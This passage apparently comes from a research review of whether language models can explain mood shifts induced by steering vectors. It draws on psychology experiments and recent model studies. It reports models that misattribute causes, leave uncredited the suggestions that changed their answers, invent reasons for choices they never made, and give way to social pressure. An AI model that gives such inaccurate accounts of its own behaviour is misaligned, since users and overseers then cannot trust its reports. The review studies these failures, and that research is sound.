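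Weak injections also require the most trials for a precise estimate. In the invented table, 200 trials at the weak setting would yield only about 19 in which the tone changed without detection. If the model named a false cause in 8 of those, the 95% interval for the third factor would run from about 23% to 64%.

### A question that assumes a change

"Why did your tone change?" presupposes that it did. A cooperative model may supply a reason whether or not there was anything to explain.

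In an example from Shkolnikov (2026), *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". After some further questions, the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". A researcher could repeat the game with the model always picking its most likely next token until the last question, and sampling at random only for the final answer. The model's state before that answer would be identical in every game, but the answers could differ. Because the differences arise only when the model answers, "7" cannot be a report of a choice made earlier in that game. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report or explanation as evidence of an earlier choice or reason.

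The spreadsheet trial has the same problem. In a sham trial, both reviews are friendly, so the correct answer to "Why did your tone change?" is that it didn't. If the model cites the duplicated freight cost as the reason, it is explaining a change that didn't happen.

Suppose a model names a false cause in 50% of steered trials with a changed tone and in 45% of sham trials. The researcher should still report a misattribution rate of 50%, rather than subtracting the sham rate to get 5%, because 50% is how often the model's explanation of a real change is wrong. The sham rate helps explain why these errors occur. This model often explains a change just because a user mentions one, and the injection has little to do with it. If the sham rate were 2%, the model would be checking the premise against its two reviews and would rarely go wrong unless there was a real change to explain.

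A more neutral wording is "Did your tone change between the two reviews, and if so, why?" But the first half invites a yes, and steering can make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) avoids this problem in a related task by altering a model's answer and checking whether the model reacts without being prompted. A researcher could likewise count how often a steered model comments on its tone before anyone asks, but when it doesn't comment, there is no explanation to assess.

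Asking the detection question first ("has anything in your state changed?") would prepare the model for "why?". The researcher can avoid this by making two copies of the conversation after the second review, then asking about detection in one and about the cause in the other. A third copy, without the vector's traces, would serve as the text-only control.

### When the conversation is partly to blame

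The explanation "Your second message was brief, so I was too" might be partly right. Models adapt to the user's style, and injected irritation could strengthen that tendency. The researcher therefore has to test whether the tone would have been different without the vector, and then whether it would have been different without the brief message.

Tone varies from one sample to the next, so a single rerun can't answer either question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 75 of 100 steered reviews are curt, compared with 5 of 100 sham reviews. If the vector never makes a curt review friendlier, it changed the tone in 75 − 5 = 70 of the 100 trials. The other five would have been curt without it, so an explanation that cites the message could be correct for those, but the researcher can't tell which five they are. Having the model always choose its most likely token would help, because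 each steered review would then have exactly one sham review to compare it with.

To test the effect of the message, the researcher keeps the vector on and replaces the brief message with a longer, friendlier one. If 70 out of 100 reviews are still curt, brevity contributed almost nothing and the model's explanation is false. If only 20 are curt, brevity mattered a great deal while the vector was on. But the explanation still leaves out an essential cause, the vector, because the same brief message produced only 5 curt reviews without it. Answers that name a real contributing cause but omit the injection belong in a separate category.

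Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use this kind of test on unsteered behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called with the values 10 and 2, giving the range of possible results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30, so the misleading names were a cause.

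They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes the rate by at most 15. By that rule, the claim that the longer message matters is true if the message cuts the number of curt reviews from 75 to 20, and false if it cuts the number only to 70. A drop to 45 falls between the two thresholds, so a study of moods would need to decide beforehand how to score it.

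Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. An AI agent based each written explanation on 5 to 15 such experiments, but many of the explanations are probably still partly wrong or miss an important cause. They also gave another AI agent three tools that turn the model's activations into descriptions or lists of features. None of the tools made the agent better at predicting which edits would change the behaviour.

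### Scoring the answers

Models that never name the injection can fail in different ways. One might deny in 90% of trials that its tone changed, while another might blame the user in 90%. Both would get the same score for naming the correct cause, but only the second would mislead the user about why the review was curt. The same explanation can also be correct in one condition and wrong in the other.

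| Answer to "Why did your tone change?" | Steered trial, tone changed | Sham trial, tone unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "It didn't." | Denial | Correct |
| "I can't tell." | No cause named | Accepts a false premise, names no cause |
| "Your message was brief." | False or partial cause | Explains a change that never happened |
| "Something in my processing shifted." | Right in kind, possibly a guess | False alarm |

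Some answers fit two labels. In "As an AI I don't have moods, but your message was brief", the model denies an inner state and also names a cause for its tone. A judge who has to choose one label may count this only as a denial and leave out the false cause, so it is better to record the two separately. A model that answers "I can't tell" to every question about itself will never name a wrong cause, so it would get an excellent score without showing any knowledge of causes.

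### Crediting a user's suggestion

The closest large count of wrongly named causes comes from an October 2026 study of influences visible in the prompt. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked language models factual questions along with a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They told each model to end with a line that began "RELIED ON:" and named any supplied information its answer depended on, or said "none" if it had answered only from its own knowledge.

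To find out whether the suggestion affected the model's answer, the researchers asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer and at most one of the four reruns produced it. They counted it as non-influential if the model had given a different answer, or if at least three reruns produced the suggested answer. They excluded cases where the model had given the suggested answer and exactly two reruns produced it.

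Two errors by a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on this task show how the rule works. In one, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the television series *Dallas*. The model answered "J.R. Ewing" and wrote that it had relied on nothing, but it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times when the suggestion was removed. In the other, a user correctly suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model wrote that it would not have given that answer without the suggestion, but it did so in all four reruns without it.

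Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, each with one correct and one wrong suggestion. Nine of the eleven credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Six of the models show the range:

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it changed the answer | Credited it when it had no effect | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
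| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Balanced accuracy averages how often a model credits a suggestion that influenced it and how often it doesn't credit one that had no effect. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini's balanced accuracy is (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, because it credited the suggestion almost as often when the suggestion had no effect as when it did. It would look like the most self-aware model in the group if judged only by the first column, where it has the highest figure.

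The rates for influential suggestions are based on 126 to 396 cases per model, because these models seldom changed their answers to match the user. The influence rule also misses some kinds of reliance, such as when a suggestion makes a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

#### Training models to name the influence

Zhou and colleagues gave three open models a stricter instruction, to name only information without which their answer would have been different, but this did not solve the problem. Qwen3-8B improved slightly but still credited only about one in five influential suggestions. Qwen3-14B credited 78% to 97% of influential suggestions, depending on the question set, but it also credited 44% to 46% of non-influential ones, and its balanced accuracy did not improve.

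Training worked much better. The researchers kept the reasoning and answer from each model's own responses and replaced only the "RELIED ON" line with what the reruns had shown. Fine-tuning on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86 on 105 test questions. Four open models reached 0.85 to 0.90, and the improvement held on larger sets. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the examples, the score stayed at 0.50, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement.

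A version of Qwen3-8B trained to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answers. A model in a mood study could therefore name the correct cause in its reasoning and still give the user an incorrect reply.

The skill transferred only in part to other kinds of influence. Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at crediting the output of a search tool, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information helped with some new kinds but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. Since the training doesn't reliably extend to other kinds of text, we have little reason to expect it to work for an injected vector.

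These results do not supply the missing third factor for moods, so the 69% to 99% of influential suggestions that nine models left uncredited should not be used as the chance of a false cause after steering. A model can find a suggestion by rereading the conversation, but a vector leaves no words to find. The "RELIED ON" line also had no option for an internal cause. Answering "none" both denies that the suggestion mattered and credits the model's own knowledge, and a mood study has to separate those two claims.

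### Models told they had made the opposite choice

In choice-blindness experiments, psychologists ask people to choose between two options, secretly swap the options, and then ask people why they chose as they did. In the original study, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first repeated this with 50 people who compared AI-written responses. The participants missed 91% of 200 swaps.

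Wu then adapted the experiment for fifteen language models. Each model read 200 pairs of responses, chose the better response in each pair and explained why. The next message falsely said that the model had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. The control condition used the same wording but named the model's actual choice.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 noticed 99 of 100 false claims. In the one it missed, the model first chose Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user said it had preferred A, it replied that A stayed "focused, clear, and relevant" and that B went off on a confusing tangent, even though its earlier judgement was still in the conversation.

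Models may avoid the error mainly by rereading what they wrote. When Wu had them give only the letter of their choice, with no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six still rejected nearly every false claim. A curt review of the spreadsheet usually includes no reasons for its tone, so models that depend on written reasons would have little to check a false explanation against.

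Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the user stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model gave way in 91.4% of trials. This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. A user who asks "why so curt?" may sound annoyed, and a model might accept blame or apologize for that reason alone. The wording and tone of the question therefore need to be the same in steered and sham trials.

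The scoring was fairly reliable. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into detected, accepted and ambiguous, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same label in 95.8% of cases. But acceptance is limited evidence about self-explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, about a different experiment, that a model that has to defend an answer it did not choose is producing a justification on demand and has no earlier decision to report.

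The false claim in Wu's study resembles asking "Why did your tone change?" after a sham trial in the spreadsheet example. In both cases the user is wrong about what the model did, and a model that gives reasons has accepted a false premise. After successful steering, the user is right that the tone changed, so the model can only be wrong about the cause. Wu's 33% could at most suggest how often some models might explain a change that never happened. Even that would be a guess, because a claim about a choice between two labelled responses is easier to check than a claim about tone.

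## What wrong explanations show about a model's access to itself

If a steered model explains its curt reply by citing the user's brief message, it has named the wrong cause. The model may still have some access to its own state, since it could detect that something changed, or identify what state it is in, and still be wrong about the cause.

The cause of the shift is especially hard for a model to identify from its own activations. Steering adds an irritation vector to the residual stream, and the later layers receive only the sum, with no marker of which part came from the researcher and which from the conversation. A large injection may produce a sum that ordinary text rarely produces, but the model would still have to infer the cause from that clue.

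A person or model can also report their current state correctly without noticing that it has changed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviews research on how well people explain their own behaviour, describes an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write the essays shifted towards the view they had defended. They reported the new opinion, but said they had held it a week earlier, when the researchers had recorded a different one. A steered model might likewise report irritation correctly but say it had felt the same during the friendly review.

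### Noticing a change and guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald's experiments on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B show the opposite failure, in which a model reports a change but usually can't name it. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in more than half of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Llama's highest rate of correct naming was 12.9%.

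Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 answers in which Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept. Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of them, about 75%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, they should sometimes guess "wave" or "ship" when the concept is "ocean", but their wrong guesses showed no such relation to the injected concepts. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts it had missed. If moods work the same way, which nobody seems to have tested, a model that notices injected irritation might guess something pleasant.

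Three further experiments test whether detecting and naming depend on different processes:

- **A visible clue.** In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." The researchers replaced this with the injected concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, the clue raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Naming gained more than detection at every layer in both models. Without an injection, the odd reply never caused a false alarm.
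- **Steering that stops early.** The researchers steered Qwen only while it read the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the correct concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later.
- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35. The decision about whether there was an injection was often clear from the first word.

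Lederman and Mahowald conclude that when the model names the injected concept correctly, it is mostly because the vector pushes that concept into the text. The early-stopping result only partly supports this. When the vector was injected at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where Qwen detected injections most often, stopping the injection early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept therefore remains in the model's stored activity, although it may influence the answer without the model recognizing it as injected.

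The researchers compare this pattern with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people give fluent explanations even where they lack access. The comparison fits the apples example fairly well, but it fits steered moods less well because Nisbett and Wilson think people lack access to something else.

### Reasons for preferring identical stockings

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked directly.

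Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it. Knit and sheerness are plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings, while its place on a table isn't. These judgements rest on general beliefs about causes, many of which are sound but misapplied to the particular case. For example, "I'm always grouchy when I don't break 100 in golf" may be true in general but wrong as an explanation of today's mood.

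The strongest evidence for this account comes from comparing people's reports about their own judgments with outsiders' predictions. Participants read a job applicant's file in which researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during an interview. They rated the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file predicted the effects from one-line descriptions.

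| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

These are correlations, so 1 would be perfect agreement. Participants were right about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' predictions were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. The text-only control is nearly the same test for models.

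Another of their experiments more closely resembles a mood shift. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. The teacher's accent was the same in both, but most students who saw the cold version found it irritating. They denied that their dislike of the teacher had affected their view of the accent, and said the accent had made them like the teacher less. A steered model would reverse cause and effect in the same way if it called a spreadsheet careless and then gave that carelessness as the reason for its own tone.

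One weakness of these studies is that Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A later article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper can be right about which pair they preferred but wrong about why.

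Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to and what they are currently sensing, and that they know their own emotions better than an observer does. But they deny that people have access to the process that leads from a stimulus to a response. On their view, a person in the spreadsheet trial would probably know that they were irritated but might be wrong about why. Lederman and Mahowald's models often couldn't name the injected content at all, and neither could Ferrara's under injected pain. A model's wrong explanation may therefore reflect a deeper gap in self-knowledge than that of a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's study.

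Another difference is that the shoppers could see where each pair lay, so anyone who knew about the position effect could have suspected it. A model can't find the steering vector by rereading the conversation, because the vector is added to its activations, not to the text.

### Bad moods and bad weather

People misattribute moods more easily than preferences between stockings, because moods often aren't obviously about anything. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested whether people stop relying on a mood once they have another explanation for it.

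In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a happy or sad event from their lives in a small, soundproofed room. The researchers told some beforehand that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, and told others that it had made earlier students elated. They then asked how satisfied the students were with their lives. Sad memories lowered satisfaction, but less when the students could blame the room for how they felt.

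In the second experiment, an interviewer who claimed to be calling from out of town phoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students reported being more satisfied on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" Looking back in *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore note that in both experiments, attributing a mood to an outside cause changed people's answers only when the mood was sad. They suggest that sad moods call for an explanation more than happy ones do.

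According to one psychological account, people judge something partly by asking themselves how they feel about it, and mistake an existing mood for a response to it. People seldom focus on the source of a mood. An emotion such as anger is usually about something, but it can fade into an irritated mood with no clear source. An injected irritation vector resembles that leftover mood because it arrives without an event to explain it.

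Researchers dispute how well the weather result replicates. One objection to a replication was that its participants had answered other survey questions first and might already have attributed their mood to those. The research-methods blog Data Colada replies that the original students had also been making judgements for hours before the phone call. It also reports Schwarz's response that the 1983 study was about misattribution, not the weather. *Subjective wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016) used data that followed the same people over time and found that day-to-day weather affects reported life satisfaction. This supports the link between weather and satisfaction, but not the claim that asking about the weather removes it.

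The comparison with models is also indirect. Schwarz and Clore's interviewer never asked students why they felt as they did, and Schwarz and Clore say that a mood can affect a person's judgement even if the person has no conscious belief about its source. Their study therefore resembles a steered model judging a spreadsheet more harshly, rather than a model explaining its tone.

Still, it suggests a test in which a researcher mentions, before the second review, that someone might have altered the model's activations. This warning should make the review friendlier if the model treats the injected state as information about the spreadsheet, but should change little if the vector simply makes harsh words more likely. The nearest existing result favours the second possibility, since telling Ou's models about the tampering didn't change the topic they wrote about. But that experiment injected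 a topic, and a warning might affect an injected mood differently.

### What should count as introspection

Whether a steered model has self-access depends partly on how self-access is defined. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a permissive definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

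Comșa and Shanahan give examples from Google's Gemini models. One wrote a short poem about elephants and then claimed that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done that, and the description most likely imitates what human writers say. They also asked an earlier Gemini model whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a low setting, it answered "relatively low" and gave as its reason that its recent responses had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan count this as minimal introspection, since the temperature shaped the text and the text led to the correct answer. At a high setting, the model didn't give an accurate report.

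Under a loose definition of introspection, a steered model that rereads a curt review it wrote and concludes that it is irritated is introspecting. But a user could reach the same conclusion from the same text. Stricter definitions therefore require privileged access, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as access that an external observer with the same behavioural data doesn't have. The paper also surveys the evidence for such access in language models and describes the results as mixed.

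In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning first, their own behaviour, such as the fifth word of an answer or their choice in an ethical dilemma. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02), which suggests that they have some information about themselves that other models lack. But a model can predict its behaviour without knowing the cause. For example, it might correctly predict that its next review will be curt but wrongly blame the user for its tone.

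#### The "reality check"

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. The model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my normal state was altered". They point out that all of a model's computation uses its internal states, and nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it classifies a film review as negative. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity passes a threshold would detect injections reliably without any second-order representation.

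Their main experiment tests whether models can tell an altered state from an unusual prompt. Besides injected and normal trials, they ran trials in which the user's message told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was added to its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the usual two-option test, with few false alarms on normal trials. But they also labelled many obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that there had been no intervention. Gemma-3-27B failed the three-option test too.

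The correct answer to "why so curt?" depends on whether the mood came from the conversation or from the steering vector. These models couldn't reliably tell which of the two a concept came from, even when the question listed both possibilities.

A model that wrongly explains a mood shift caused by steering may still have access to its own states. In a footnote, Singh and colleagues observe that a system that does monitor its states could represent what a state contains without having any information about its origin. A model could also learn to recognize the typical marks of an injection without monitoring its states at all. Whether a model correctly names the source is therefore weak evidence about the kind of introspection Singh and colleagues have in mind.

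#### A defence of limited introspection

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count it as introspective access if the model's report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

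In one experiment, researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue. Gemma-3-12B found the right position in 66% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 44%, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

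The team then looked for the attention heads responsible, the units that move information between tokens. In each model, a set of 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select which one. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the model usually reported the router heads' position. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the position.

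A model can hold information about where a change occurred and still deny that one occurred. But Llama's reports weren't very dependable. With digit labels in shuffled order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

A model that can locate an injection also needn't have broad access to itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had injected a vector into. With a vector four times the usual activation length, the model was right 89.6% of the time for injections at the first layer but only 37.7% of the time at the seventh, so failing at one layer doesn't show a general inability. However, a simple classifier recovered the location 37.2% of the time from a network with random weights, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The architecture itself carries traces of a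 large disturbance forward, so a model may only need to learn to read an easily available signal.

Applied to the spreadsheet trial, these definitions give different verdicts on the same reports:

| What the steered model reports | Comșa and Shanahan | Zou and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm irritated", inferred from its own curt text | Introspection | Not introspection | Not introspection |
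| "Something changed", based on its activations | Introspection | Introspection, unless the change directly produces the answer | Privileged access, but no proof of second-order computation |
| "Your message was brief", when that had no effect | Not introspection | Not introspection | Not introspection |

Under all three definitions, the misattribution does not count as introspection, but a model that gives this answer could still have access to the irritation itself.

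### When blaming the conversation is reasonable

A model that wrongly attributes a mood shift to the conversation could still be making the best inference from the evidence it has. Researchers inject vectors into very few conversations, while users' messages routinely influence tone.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. For any possible cause H of a curt review,

P(H | curt) = P(curt | H) × P(H) / P(curt)

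P(H) is the probability of the cause before anyone looks at the tone, and P(curt | H) is the probability of a curt review if that cause is present. P(curt) is the overall probability of a curt review, the sum of P(curt | H) × P(H) over all the causes. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains an injection, and 10% of conversations contain text that pushes the model towards curtness. All the numbers here are invented, and for simplicity the causes never overlap.

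| Cause | Before seeing the tone | Chance of a curt review | Product | After seeing a curt review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something in the conversation | 10% | 30% | 3% | 62.4% |
| An injection | 0.01% | 70% | 0.007% | 0.15% |
| Neither (ordinary variation) | 89.99% | 2% | 1.8% | 37.4% |

An injection makes a curt review far more likely than any other cause does, but injections are so rare that one is still a very improbable explanation for a curt review. The best single guess is that the conversation caused it.

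The same guess can be poor in an experiment. If researchers inject a vector in half the trials and the other causes stay in the same proportions to one another, the probability of an injection after a curt review rises to about 94%. A model could use that figure only if someone told it how often injections occur. A model that believes it is in an ordinary conversation can reason well and still be wrong in nearly every steered trial.

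Access to its own internal states wouldn't necessarily change the model's answer either. Suppose the model has an internal alarm that goes off in 40% of conversations with an injection and 0.5% of those without one, regardless of tone. The alarm is 80 times as likely with an injection as without. After a curt review and an alarm, the probability of an injection rises from 0.15% to about 10%, but the conversation remains the most likely cause, at 56%. For an injection to become more likely than not, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. Lindsey's 100 control trials are far too few to establish a rate that low.

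A model could have real access to its state and still reasonably name the wrong cause of a mood shift. A wrong explanation therefore doesn't show that the model lacks this access, at least when it has no reason to expect steering.

#### What a reasonable model would do differently

The defence doesn't justify near-certainty, even though injections are rare. In the invented example, the conversation has a 62% probability of being the cause, so "Your message was brief, so I was too" is too confident an answer. A well-calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, would answer that the message was probably the reason but that its tone might have varied anyway. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people are most confident when the possible causes are few, noticeable and plausible, whether or not those causes had any effect. A short message and a duplicated freight cost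 meet those conditions.

If the model uses its internal state, its answers should also differ from those of the text-only control. In the example, the text-only copy gives an injection a probability of 0.15%, while the steered model gives it 10% after an alarm. Both would name the conversation as the most likely cause, so a researcher who counted only the top answer would miss the difference. The researcher would have to ask for the probability of each cause or read it from the model's output probabilities.

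The available evidence on this comparison is unfavourable to the models, though it concerns states rather than causes. In Ferrara's three smaller configurations, the model chose the same category with the vector as from the text alone in 99.7% of steered trials for Llama, 100% for Qwen2.5-7B and 98.7% for Qwen2.5-7B with its denials trained away. After the strongest fear injection, Llama appeared to succeed under one wording by reporting a non-emotional push in 15 of 120 trials, but a copy given only the text did so in 20.

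The rarity of injections also does little to explain these results. In two of the three wordings, Ferrara told the model that someone might have altered its activations, which should have made an injection seem much more likely. The shifts in some output probabilities could still reflect a weak internal signal.

A model that blames the conversation equally often with and without the vector may still be reasoning well, as a reader of the transcript would. Its explanations count against self-access because they don't differ between the two conditions. The same would be true of a model that blamed steering equally often in both, even though it would name the right cause when the vector was present.

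### Training reports to depend on the state

Training might teach models to use their internal states when they report on themselves, if they don't already, but a model can also learn to give correct reports without using those states. For example, a model trained on conversations with rude users to report irritation could learn to report it whenever a user is rude. It would score well until someone changed its irritation without changing the text.

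In October 2026, Tang, Kim and colleagues showed in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary fine-tuning often has this result, which they call causal bypass. They trained small models to report exact internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at the word "hello". They chose these quantities because they could overwrite a single neuron's value and know exactly what the model should report.

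After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' reports of neuron activity closely matched the real values on natural text. The researchers then overwrote the values while leaving the text unchanged. For neurons in the second layer, close to the question, the correlation between the report and the new value could reach 0.86. For neurons in late layers, at words further from the question, the correlation fell to chance. Those reports depended on clues in the text that normally accompany the neuron's activity.

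The remedy was to overwrite values during training too. The model saw the same kinds of text with randomly chosen values inserted, and learned to report whatever value was actually there. The quantity that training minimized was

L = w·L(natural) + (1 − w)·L(overwritten) + β·L(drift)

The first two terms measure errors in reporting natural and overwritten values, and w sets the balance between them. The last term penalizes changes to the model's ordinary predictions. Training this way greatly improved reports of overwritten values, most of all in the middle layers, without worsening reports of natural values. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was larger on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali.

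Tang and colleagues argue that a faithful reporter must be accurate on both natural and overwritten values. Accuracy only on natural values suggests bypass, while accuracy only on overwritten values suggests that the model detects anomalies but can't read its normal activity. A test of mood reports should therefore include both irritation injected while the text is neutral and irritation that arises from the conversation. Ferrara's trained reporters named injected states when the text gave no clue, but this result covers only the injected case.

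The new skill carried over to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers absent from training. When the researchers identified features by descriptions in ordinary language, hoping the meaning would help, the models generalized only on natural values, which again suggests bypass. A model that already reports anger correctly might therefore need separate training to report irritation.

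Even a model that accurately detected its own irritation would not necessarily know what had caused it. Researchers could induce equally strong irritation with a vector in some trials and a rude user in others, then train the model to name the source. Singh and colleagues think models could probably learn to tell such cases apart. But a model might do so by recognizing traces that only an artificial vector leaves, which would not help it explain to a user in an ordinary conversation why it was so curt.
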